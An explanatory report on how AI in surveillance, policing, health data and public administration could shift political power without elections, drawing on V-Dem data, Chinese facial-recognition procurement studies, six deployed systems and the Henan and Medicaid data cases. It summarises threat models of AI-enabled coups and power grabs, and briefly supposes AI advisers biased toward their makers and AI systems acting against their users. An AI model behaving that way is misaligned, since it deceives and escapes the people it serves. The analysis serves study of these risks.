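# How AI in finance, health, defence and infrastructure could shift political power without an election

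## What it means for power to shift without an election

Governments and companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) into payments, health records, weapons, policing, communications and public administration. Researchers in several fields ask whether this can change who controls a country without an election, or while elections continue but decide less.

Political power here means the ability to make decisions that bind a whole population and to get them carried out. Power concentration means that fewer people make a growing share of the consequential decisions and fewer others can stop them. A minister who takes over more decisions gains less power if a court can still overrule them, so the second part of this definition matters as much as the first.

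Payments, hospitals, armed forces, electricity and communications are examples of critical systems, whose failure or misuse harms a whole country. In *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, Diez and Beer (2026) point out that private firms built many of the systems through which states "perceive, coordinate and act". Their main example is Palantir, a US company whose software lets governments combine information and coordinate organisations. They argue that democratic theory has focused much more on public debate than on these systems, so people often treat choices about their design as technical or procurement matters.

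Much of the public worry about AI and democracy concerns election campaigns, especially faked video. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, treat elections as only one of four areas where AI affects democracy, along with citizen deliberation, government services and social cohesion. They cite researchers who think generative AI affected the many elections of 2024 less than people had feared. They also cite a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of US federal employees reported using an AI application daily or several times a week. An official who uses AI to work faster has not gained power over anyone, and George and Klaus expect better services to strengthen democracy where trust has declined. But the survey figure does mean that officials now use AI in offices that make decisions between elections.

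### When elections continue but decide less

A coup is the familiar way to take power without a vote. Political scientists call a slower way executive aggrandizement. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* describes it as a government eroding democracy by gradually taking control of the institutions that arbitrate political competition. The government may have won its election fairly. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More autocracies worldwide but democratic resistance is growing*, the foundation's democracy expert Sabine Donner says that many elected governments have hollowed out core institutions to secure their hold on power.

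The most detailed measurements come from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which collects ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines electoral democracy as a system with free, fair and recurring elections in which elected officials actually hold political power. Liberal democracy adds a legislature and courts that can check the executive, and a rule of law that protects civil liberties. At the end of 2025, only 7% of the world's people lived in liberal democracies. Another 19% lived in what *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (UTS, 2026) calls a "democratic shell", with free and fair elections but badly weakened checks. That 19% includes countries whose checks were never strong, so it is not a count of power shifts.

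The United States in 2025 is a clearer case of change. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, the lowest level in more than a century, and its score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Its election scores did not change, partly because V-Dem's experts re-score election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 figures rest on the 2024 vote. In the judgement of Nord and colleagues, legislative constraints fell because the majority in Congress, which belonged to the president's party, largely stopped using Congress's legal powers. Congress kept those powers, so a different majority could use them again.

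AI plays almost no part in that account, which is based on executive orders, dismissals, spending disputes and conflicts with judges. Power can therefore shift between elections without AI, so even where AI is used, a claim that it made a difference needs evidence.

### Four restraints on rulers

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting, a familiar restraint on those in power, as a way for people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, because one that pursues other goals will not stay in office. It also points out that rulers can limit citizens' freedom, for instance by restricting speech. AI may help people who already hold power more than it helps everyone else.

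Between elections, courts and legislatures can strike down an order, refuse money or open an investigation. But they are slow, and Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds" will still work at AI speeds, in a passage quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi. This is a conjecture about future systems, but courts already face the same difficulty when they rule months after the event.

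A third restraint is the state's need for its citizens' work and taxes. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that studies large global risks, argues that a government has a selfish reason to look after its citizens, whatever its leaders think of democracy. Happier and healthier people are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel.

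Finally, rulers need other people to carry out their orders. Officials, soldiers and staff can decline an order, delay it or report it, a check known as human refusal. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on military personnel and civil servants. Hadshar said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs a lot of willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be".

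The last two restraints can constrain even a government that faces no competitive election. For nearly three years, Chinese local officials enforced strict "zero Covid" lockdowns. In November 2022, people across the country protested, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of restrictions since the pandemic began. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats the reversal as a vivid example of those limits. It also mentions mounting economic and administrative strain, so the protests may not have been the main cause. Still, a state with some of the world's most extensive surveillance changed course within weeks when the burden of enforcement became too great.

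The restraints also depend on one another. A court can't enforce its own rulings and relies on officials to obey them. If those officials are replaced by software that only the head of government controls, the court also loses some of its power to have rulings carried out, even though its legal powers haven't changed.

### Six mechanisms

The cases in the following sections involve six ways that AI, or a large data system that includes some AI, could weaken these restraints.

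- Cheaper surveillance: software does watching, listening and matching that once needed many paid people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six deployed systems, stress this fall in cost and labour, since states spied on their citizens long before AI.
- Repurposing: an agency turns a system built for one public purpose, such as health, to another, such as policing. People who accepted the first use may get no say over the second.
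- Loss of human refusal: software takes over a step that an official or soldier used to perform, and with it goes the person who could have said no. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe automated administration as removing human discretion from government.
- Supplier control: a state comes to depend on a system that a company can change, restrict or withdraw. *The Last Vote* (2025) warns that governments which adopt a few companies' models for public services may hand consequential decisions to private bodies that voters cannot hold to account.
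- Exclusive access: only a few people can use the most capable AI systems, so they can plan, persuade or attack with means that their opponents lack.
- Loss of economic dependence on citizens: AI does the work that people used to do, and the companies that own it pay most of the taxes. The government then has less to lose by neglecting its people.

The first four are well documented in existing systems. Exclusive access exists to a degree, because companies withhold some models from the public, but it has not yet had the large political effects that people fear. The loss of economic dependence on citizens is for now a hypothesis about an economy far more automated than today's.

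### Two bodies of research and three routes

Two groups of scholars study these questions, mostly looking at different actors. One group studies governments that use AI to repress. It usually calls this AI-enabled authoritarianism, meaning the use of AI for practices that weaken accountability or repress opposition, in autocracies or democracies. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) survey two such practices: collecting information about citizens to target some of them, and controlling the information that reaches citizens. They explicitly exclude the power of private companies but say they do not consider it less important.

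This literature draws on real systems documented in contracts, audits and investigative reporting. It is weaker on causation, because repressive governments do many things at once. Barez and colleagues take no position on whether machine learning has played a central part in the worldwide turn towards authoritarianism.

The other group studies how a few developers or officials could gain control of a country through AI much more capable than today's. It includes work on AI-enabled coups and on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Because these events have not happened, the work relies on expected capabilities and historical analogy. The field is small, and in 2025 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk. Much depends on further technical progress. Hadshar said in an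 interview that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

Grey and Segerie discuss corporate and state concentration of power side by side, as distinct patterns with similar outcomes. This approach seems more useful for critical systems, because a police force that runs on a company's software raises questions about both kinds of concentration.

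80,000 Hours describes three routes by which power could become extremely concentrated. In a power grab, people use AI to seize control of existing institutions. Economic forces could make some actors so rich that they can easily influence those institutions or do without them. Epistemic interference makes people less able to see what is happening and to act together in their own interest, whether through deliberate deception, secrecy, biased AI advisers or the speed of change. The experts it consulted disagreed about which route matters most, and 80,000 Hours is most worried about combinations of them.

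The six mechanisms fit this division only roughly, because the division describes paths to an extreme outcome in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future.

| Mechanism | Restraint it weakens most | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper surveillance | Votes, by making opposition riskier to organise | Epistemic interference; also helps power grabs |
| Repurposing | Courts and legislatures | Power grabs, in a mild form |
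| Loss of human refusal | Cooperation of officials and soldiers | Power grabs |
| Supplier control | Votes, courts and legislatures | Economic forces |
| Exclusive access | Potentially all four | Power grabs and epistemic interference |
| Loss of economic dependence on citizens | Need for work and taxes | Economic forces |

Surveillance fits the article's account of epistemic interference least well. That account is mainly about confusion and manipulation, but people under surveillance may fully understand their situation and stay at home because they are afraid.

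In an interview, Hadshar illustrates how power could shift in a country like the United States while elections continue. In her scenario, political parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to choose their candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Voters without jobs pick whoever offers the best handouts. A small unelected group decides foreign policy and investment.

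80,000 Hours lists several good reasons to doubt that things would go so far. AI may turn out less powerful than its developers expect, or competitors may keep pace with the leader. Voters, journalists and today's powerful people have something to lose and will resist if they can tell what is going on. A would-be usurper might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could act against their user. These objections are strongest against the most extreme outcome, and have little bearing on whether a particular government has already used a health database to stop people from travelling to a protest.

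### What counts as evidence of a power shift

Many AI systems in government are inaccurate or discriminatory but do not shift power. Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly refuses payment to thousands of families. This is a serious harm, but power has not shifted if the same minister still answers for the agency, the families can appeal, and parliament can switch the software off. If the software were instead perfectly accurate but let the president's office stop payments to any household without going through the agency, the president would gain a great deal of power without any malfunction.

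*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper includes cases in which the technology does exactly what its operators intend.

For the cases that follow, this comes down to three questions.

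1. Who can now decide something that they could not decide before? Laws, contracts and access rights are better evidence here than a system's advertised capabilities.
2. Who can no longer object? The answer has to come from practice. Sania and colleagues use the term symbolic safeguards for accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement, and a right of appeal that nobody can use in time belongs in that category.
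3. Can anyone reverse the change, and at what cost? *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that emergency powers can harden into permanent authority where no mechanism exists for ending them after the crisis.

A shift in power can be reversed fully or only partly, as two cases that did not involve AI illustrate. Nord and colleagues report that Guatemala's democracy score had fully recovered by 2025, after an opposition victory in 2023. Poland also changed government after its 2023 election, and the new coalition began undoing its predecessor's capture of state institutions. Parts of that legacy proved hard to remove, and Poland's democracy score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level.

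A case can be strong evidence of a shift on one question and weak evidence on another. A company that cuts off an army's satellite link during an operation has plainly made a decision that used to belong to the state, but it may hold that power only until the army finds another supplier. When the answers do point to a real shift, AI's contribution still has to be established, because a shared database, a dismissed official or an ordinary contract sometimes explains the whole shift.

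## Facial recognition and policing systems: China's purchases and six systems compared

Surveillance has three steps: collecting information about people, working out who did what, and acting on it. Cameras made the first step easy decades ago, but a city with thousands of cameras still needed people to watch the footage. Facial recognition software automates much of the second step. It turns a face into numbers and compares them with those of faces in a database, so one operator can search for a person across a whole city. Police still have to carry out the last step, usually an arrest.

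In a paper on AI and repression, Steven Feldstein argues that this technology also appeals to rulers because it lowers costs and helps solve "principal-agent loyalty problems", the risk that people who work for a ruler won't do what the ruler wants. An informant can lie, and a police officer can ignore a neighbour in a protest march. With a camera network, the ruler has to trust fewer informants and officers. Cheaper surveillance could therefore weaken their power to refuse orders, as well as weakening the opposition. Some of the best data on whether this happens come from China.

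### What Chinese police bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition and autocratic rule in China strengthen each other. They used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched nearly three million government procurement contracts and found 28,023 that police and other public security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. They also collected the software registrations of 7,837 such companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

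Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, had about 18 more reported events of unrest, purchases in the next quarter rose by roughly 0.7 contracts, against an average of 1.7 per quarter. This means that a rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher than normal before the unrest, and most of the rise came in the quarter after it.

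This pattern could still be a coincidence, since a fast-growing city might have both more land disputes and more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as what economists call an instrumental variable. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives a police department no obvious reason to sign a software contract three months later. If purchases still follow the part of unrest that weather explains, unrest is probably the cause.

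The researchers gathered 18 weather measures, from rainfall to visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. The procedure also included whether unrest was under way elsewhere in China on the same day. Purchases followed weather-driven unrest, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate may be too high. The procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison. Without the information about unrest elsewhere, weather predicted local unrest only weakly. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size is less certain.

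### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

A simple comparison of places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually goes with unrest has a smaller effect where police already own a lot of the technology. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

unrest = a × weather + b × stock + c × (weather × stock)

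"Weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "stock" is the facial recognition that local police had bought by the previous quarter. All quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. The estimates are 0.92 for a and −0.23 for c. A one-standard-deviation increase in "weather" therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations when the stock is average, and by 0.69, a quarter less, when the stock is one standard deviation above average. In the basic model, c is statistically significant only at the 10% level, but it is significant at the usual 5% level once the model allows for differences related to population.

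Where police had bought both facial recognition and many high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, which suggests that the software matters.

Beraja and colleagues also checked whether well-run local governments both buy more modern technology and have fewer protests. If so, places that bought facial recognition for hospitals, schools and state banks should also have had less unrest, but these purchases had no statistically clear effect. The result also hardly changed when they accounted for police hiring. But the police still chose where to buy, so other measures that came with the purchases, such as more informants or longer detentions, could explain part of the drop.

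The hiring data are the most direct evidence of cheaper surveillance. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of recruits went into desk jobs. This fits Feldstein's point about relying on fewer agents. But the departments were still recruiting, and hiring figures don't show whether the remaining officers found it harder to refuse an order.

### The loop between police and industry

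The companies gained too. Beraja and colleagues counted a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Politically motivated contracts also raised the chance that a company would start exporting by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, roughly tripling it.

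Police data are a likely reason. Departments hold huge numbers of face images and hours of street video, which a company can use to train one product for the police and another for a retailer. Contracts with hospitals and other non-police bodies in the same places had smaller effects on software production than police contracts did, though the difference is not statistically significant in the version of the analysis that adjusts for company size and contract value.

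These results form a loop. Protest leads police to buy facial recognition, and the contracts give companies money and data, which they use to develop new products. Police can then buy these products, and they face less protest. Economists have usually expected autocracy to hold back innovation, since rulers may seize successful businesses and new wealth may create rivals. Beraja and colleagues use the term "AI-tocracy" for a situation in which the loop is strong enough to overcome these problems, so that the regime and the industry sustain each other.

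But they estimated each link separately. They measured police capability by counting contracts, so they did not observe whether the newer software suppressed more protest than the old. They inferred officials' motives from the timing of contracts. Because they studied only facial recognition, they could not tell whether the extra work on it reduced work on other kinds of AI. They also warn against concluding that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

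The study is not evidence of a transfer of power either. China's police answered to the Communist Party before they bought any of this software, and no court or legislature lost authority to them. The population's ability to protest seems to have declined. In a country without competitive elections, protest is one of the few ways people can punish a government for bad decisions, so this decline weakens a real restraint. Beraja and colleagues did not study whether any government policy changed as a result.

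### Sales to other governments

Chinese companies also sell abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on 1,636 international surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Among the 100 largest economies, established democracies signed an average of 18 deals each to import this technology, while autocracies and weak democracies signed fewer than nine. But China made more deals per country with autocracies and weak democracies, averaging 2.2 with each, compared with 1.6 with each established democracy. After allowing for wealth and distance, and using other advanced technologies as a baseline, Beraja and colleagues found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance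 AI to autocracies and weak democracies. There was no such difference in American exports. Three of the 23 US companies in the data have policies against some of these sales, but the pattern was similar before the first of those policies appeared in 2018.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years with more unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation. The estimates are imprecise, but their purchases of American surveillance AI and other advanced Chinese technology did not rise in the same way. Their imports of Chinese weapons did follow a similar pattern, which makes it more plausible that governments wanted the surveillance AI for control.

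Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues think a government that wants more control may buy surveillance and weaken elections at the same time, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest, 1 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. The gap would have nearly closed if three countries had turned out differently.

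### Six systems in detail

Trade and procurement data show little about who could have stopped a particular system. Sania and colleagues followed six systems through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, technical development, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. Four of the systems belong to states that V-Dem classifies as democracies, and two to states it classifies as autocracies.

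| System | Operator | Use | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | US police, businesses and neighbourhood groups | Reads vehicle number plates | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | 13 UK police forces | Identify suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | City of Amsterdam | Flags possible welfare fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israeli military | Recommends people in Gaza as targets | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
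| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Police in Xinjiang, China | Combines data on residents and flags suspects | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow authorities | Recognises faces in the metro, for fares and policing | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues took six characteristics of authoritarian rule from earlier political science research and looked for features of each system that served those characteristics.

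- Coercive capacity is the extent to which the executive monopolises force and threats. Lavender contributed directly to lethal force, with loose definitions of a military target and an error rate of about 10% in identifying people.
- Accountability erosion is the weakening or removal of oversight. Britain has only a patchwork of recommendations on facial recognition, so police who operate the vans largely decide for themselves what use is proportionate.
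- Symbolic safeguards exist on paper but have little effect. The Israeli military said that analysts checked each of Lavender's targets against international law. According to investigative reporting, they spent about 20 seconds confirming that the person was male.
- Information control includes invasive monitoring as well as censorship and propaganda. IJOP draws on medical, location and electricity or other utility data, private communications and even records of second-hand cars.
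- Anticipatory repression means coercion before anyone has acted. Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest had yet begun.
- Boundary control excludes groups from political life and legal protection. Some cameras that supply IJOP run software meant to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang.

Sfera is a clear example of repurposing. Moscow introduced it as a faster way to pay metro fares, and police then used it against protesters, much as officials in Henan later misused health codes. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests, according to OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group cited by Sania and colleagues. That is a small number for a city of Moscow's size, but it leaves out anyone who avoided a protest for fear of the station cameras.

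IJOP's cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom police should detain. Image recognition made it easier to fill the database, though officials could also enter information by hand, such as a resident's donation to a mosque. A government with a large database, a list of suspicious behaviours and enough police could probably have carried out much of the same campaign without AI.

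### Why both central control and fragmentation weaken oversight

IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six. Executive authorities control them and connect them to many other data sources, and few other institutions can veto their use. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data limits how such data is handled, kept and transferred, but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement agencies, which are the most likely to use Sfera against opponents.

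Flock Safety, a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 US cities, has the opposite structure. Its customers, who include police forces, businesses, homeowners' associations and individuals, own the data their cameras collect. Private customers get no legal or ethical training and generally face weaker rules than police do. Informal data sharing between these customers and police has also given federal agencies a way around state laws on number-plate data.

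Flock's safeguards also depend on its users. Police officers have to record a reason for each search, but many of the reasons are too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Sania and colleagues cite a report by the news site 404 Media about a Texas officer who searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. They also cite the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on police searches for protesters and activists. In such cases, an officer can search cameras far beyond the area where local voters and officials can hold the police to account.

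Nobody can shut down all of such a network. A city council can end its own contract, but a nearby homeowners' association may keep its cameras. Sania and colleagues add that the company can't detect misuse by its customers. Each participant can blame another. In Moscow, by contrast, everyone knows who is responsible, but no independent body can do much about it.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Amsterdam's welfare department built it to detect possible fraud in benefit applications. In tests before the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and people with non-Western nationalities. It also performed worse than the existing method, and city officials cited this when they ended the project.

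That decision was easier because the city had developed the system itself, outside evaluators had examined it, the results were public, and the old method was still available. Sania and colleagues conclude that governments should set minimum performance standards before a pilot begins, because clear criteria help officials withdraw a system without losing face.

Public test results can't be the whole explanation, because British police also allowed outside evaluations of facial recognition and published pilot results. The BBC reported that the technology wrongly matched about 2,000 people with possible criminals at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, yet police use has expanded since then. One likely difference is that the police justify the vans as a public safety measure. A police chief who gives up facial recognition may be blamed for the next serious crime, whereas a welfare office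 that gives up a poor fraud model loses some money at worst. This explanation can't be tested with only one dismantled system.

SlimmeCheck is also the weakest example of a power shift, because the same city government was accountable for welfare decisions throughout and was able to stop the project. Central control helped here, since one authority could end all of it. Moscow lacks an independent institution that could make the authorities do the same.

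### How far six cases can go

Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies. They found no clear pattern by type of government, and they argue that people in democracies should worry about these features too. The examples of vague search records and hurried checks support that argument, but the study is much weaker evidence that the type of government makes little difference.

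The comparison covers six systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that used AI and had enough public documentation in English. It leaves the study of features that restrain misuse to future work. It also lacks a comparison group of harmless systems, such as hospital networks, which may share just as much data without ever being useful to the police. These two gaps make it impossible to tell how often wide data sharing leads to repression.

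Outcomes also differed more than features did. Police used two of the systems to detain protesters or large numbers of a minority, both in autocracies, while the one system that officials dismantled was in a democracy. Lavender fits this pattern less clearly because Israel holds competitive elections. But the people it marked as targets lived in Gaza and could not vote in those elections, so the usual democratic restraint did little to protect them.

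The evidence on the six systems is uneven. Sania and colleagues did most of their research in July and August 2025, using news investigations, leaked material, audits and official statements. Technical details were scarce for every system except SlimmeCheck. The 20-second figure for Lavender rests on investigative reports that conflict with the military's account, and the count of Moscow detentions comes from a group that opposes the detentions.

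### The dictator's information problem

Surveillance helps a ruler only if it produces useful information. An old argument for doubting this is that fear of punishment makes people hide their opinions and officials pass on good news, so a ruler who frightens people more knows less about them.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI can make this worse. A model trained on a government's records also learns the errors in them. If police have mostly arrested members of one religious group, for example, the model will predict danger from that group and may overlook angry pensioners or unpaid soldiers. Leaders then see their assumptions confirmed by a system that looks objective. Farrell and colleagues think leaders will not notice much of this bias and so can hardly correct it.

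Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls a related difficulty the "authoritarian data problem". To test it on Chinese censorship, he ran ten million posts from the social network Weibo through a Chinese social media company's own model for detecting sensitive content, according to *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he reports that AI censorship was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that people censor themselves or switch to coded language, which leaves less sensitive material for training.

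This is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, in which police contracts led to more and newer software, because the two kinds of software are trained on different data. Censorship models are trained on what people choose to write, and frightened people write less. Faces are much harder to hide, so more cameras and police contracts give developers of facial recognition more training data, whatever the people pictured think of the government.

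Police may also be able to repress a movement just by identifying its members. If people march past a camera, police don't have to guess who is discontented. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), concludes that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. To make arrests before a holiday, the Moscow police needed a list of past protesters and a way to find them, but not an accurate picture of public opinion.

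Prediction is harder, because someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. Suppose a city of ten million people contains 1,000 protest organisers, and a system finds 900 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The police then have about 100,900 suspects, and fewer than one in a hundred is an organiser. A stricter threshold would spare most of the innocent people but miss more organisers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this a calibration dilemma, because the government provokes a backlash if the threshold is low and overlooks real threats if it is high.

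How much the dilemma restrains a government depends on who suffers from the mistakes. In Xinjiang, the authorities accepted vague and arbitrary signs of guilt, and the people they wrongly detained could do little to retaliate. The same error rate among party members or residents of Beijing would have been far more dangerous for the leadership. Inaccurate systems can therefore help a government repress a weak minority even if they are a poor way to control a whole country.

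A government that identifies protesters well may still fail to understand why they are angry. The protests against China's Covid lockdowns, for example, broke out despite years of police spending on facial recognition. A government also needs officers who are willing to arrest the people it identifies, at least until it has autonomous forces that could replace those officers.

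## Health data systems: Henan's health codes, US Medicaid records and England's NHS platform

Health systems let a government find or restrict people without cameras. During an epidemic, health officials may confine people who have committed no crime. In ordinary times, patients tell clinics where they live because they want treatment. Another part of government can take over the power to confine people, or copy patient data and use it under its own powers. Both are repurposing, as with Sfera in the Moscow metro.

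Repurposing health data costs little because a health agency has already paid to build the database. The public has cooperated because the original purpose seemed reasonable. A new user may need only a login, a file or an agreement between two agencies. The data is also accurate, since people seeking treatment have little reason to give a hospital a false address.

### Red codes for bank customers in Henan

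On 18 April 2022, customers of several small Chinese banks, mostly in Henan province, found they could no longer withdraw their money, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Many lived elsewhere in China and planned to gather on 13 June in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022) describes how their Covid health codes turned red when they arrived, or even just made plans to travel.

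The health code was a colour in a phone app that determined whether a person could enter public places and use services. According to Sixth Tone, only people infected with COVID-19 and their close contacts were supposed to get a red code. Red codes stopped healthy depositors from reaching Zhengzhou and stopped those already there from protesting outside the local banking regulator.

Zhengzhou's Commission for Discipline Inspection, the local Communist Party body that investigates misconduct, reported on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. According to Sixth Tone, only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, so the city's officials had restricted 871 people elsewhere.

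Two senior members of the city's Covid command made the decision, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Feng Xianbin was a deputy head of the Party commission that oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang Linlin led the city's Communist Youth League. They told three other people to carry it out. Caixin (2022) reports that one of the five was an executive of a big data company. Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post reports that the Covid task force's officials in charge of "social control" assigned the red codes. People responsible for public order could therefore change a health record, and any medical check the system may have required did not stop them.

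AI played little or no part in turning the depositors' health codes red. The normal rule for a red code was simple, and officials overrode it. A list of names would have been enough to identify the depositors. Some arrived in Zhengzhou with green codes, which turned red only after someone had identified the holders as people with a grievance.

More importantly, the health code reduced the number of people who could refuse to help. Without it, the city would have needed many police officers to keep 1,317 people away from a protest, and some officers might have sympathised with people who had lost their savings. With the code, two officials had to persuade only three others. Guards at stations and office buildings then turned away people with red codes, as a health rule required, and had no way of knowing that those people were healthy.

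### What the punishment showed

Depositors complained online and to journalists, and the discipline authorities opened an investigation on 17 June. They promised to punish anyone who had broken Henan's rules on health codes (Cao, 2022, *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*). Five days later they announced that they had disciplined all five people for turning codes red "for non-epidemic reasons" (China Daily, *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*).

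Local officials in China therefore can't use such a system however they like. The Party had its own reason to step in, because people who suspect that a red code is political will stop taking it seriously as a health warning. But the Party was disciplining its own members after a public scandal. No court heard the depositors, and the investigation began after the date of their planned protest.

The punishment may not have ended the practice. In July, depositors again found their codes had turned red. Yicai Global reported that the cause was not yet known. It could have been a new order, an error or a real health restriction, and depositors had no independent body that could find out which.

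### How Medicaid data reached immigration officers

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Most immigrants without legal status can't get full coverage, but Medicaid pays hospitals for some of their emergency care, so its records include addresses for many of them.

Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, had a policy of not using Medicaid records for that work. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told patients on its website that it used their information only to run health programmes. In June 2025, CMS began sharing patient data with ICE. The two agencies signed a formal agreement in July, after objections from inside the government. The agreement gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people,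 according to *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of California and other states' lawsuit against the transfer.

The government relied on broad immigration statutes, including one under which federal records on the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" on request to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that such sharing could be lawful but objected to how it had begun. In his first ruling, issued on 12 August as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he found that states, doctors and patients had relied on the old policy. The agencies had apparently dropped it without weighing the damage to Medicaid or considering whether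 ICE needed more than addresses. He barred ICE from using data from 20 states for immigration enforcement until the agencies had made a reasoned decision.

By late November the agencies had written down their reasons. ICE's memo gave "little to no weight" to the fact that immigrants without legal status had relied on the earlier assurances. Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but thought them good enough for basic information. On 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a second order, which by then covered 22 states. CMS may share their data with ICE only on three conditions:

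- The data come from Medicaid.
- They concern only non-citizens who are living in the country unlawfully.
- They contain nothing beyond citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number.

If CMS can't separate this information from health records or from data on citizens and lawful residents, it may not share it at all.

The assurance that had protected patients for twelve years was only a policy, which two agencies could withdraw if they adequately explained why. Patients had no way of knowing the protection was so weak. In a footnote to his August order, Chhabria doubted that CMS could have kept the policy if Homeland Security had opposed it.

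### What happened to the limits

CMS broke the court's limits within days. On 7 January 2026, it sent ICE a file on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally, according to an NPR report published by LAist, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*, 2026). In late May, Chhabria paused the sharing itself.

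ICE was supposed to delete the January data. In July, the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the large file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy, searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the old one. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no further copies, but that it was technically difficult to be sure the agency had found every version. A court can order an agency to stop using a database and check whether it obeys, but neither can be certain a file is gone once staff have copied it.

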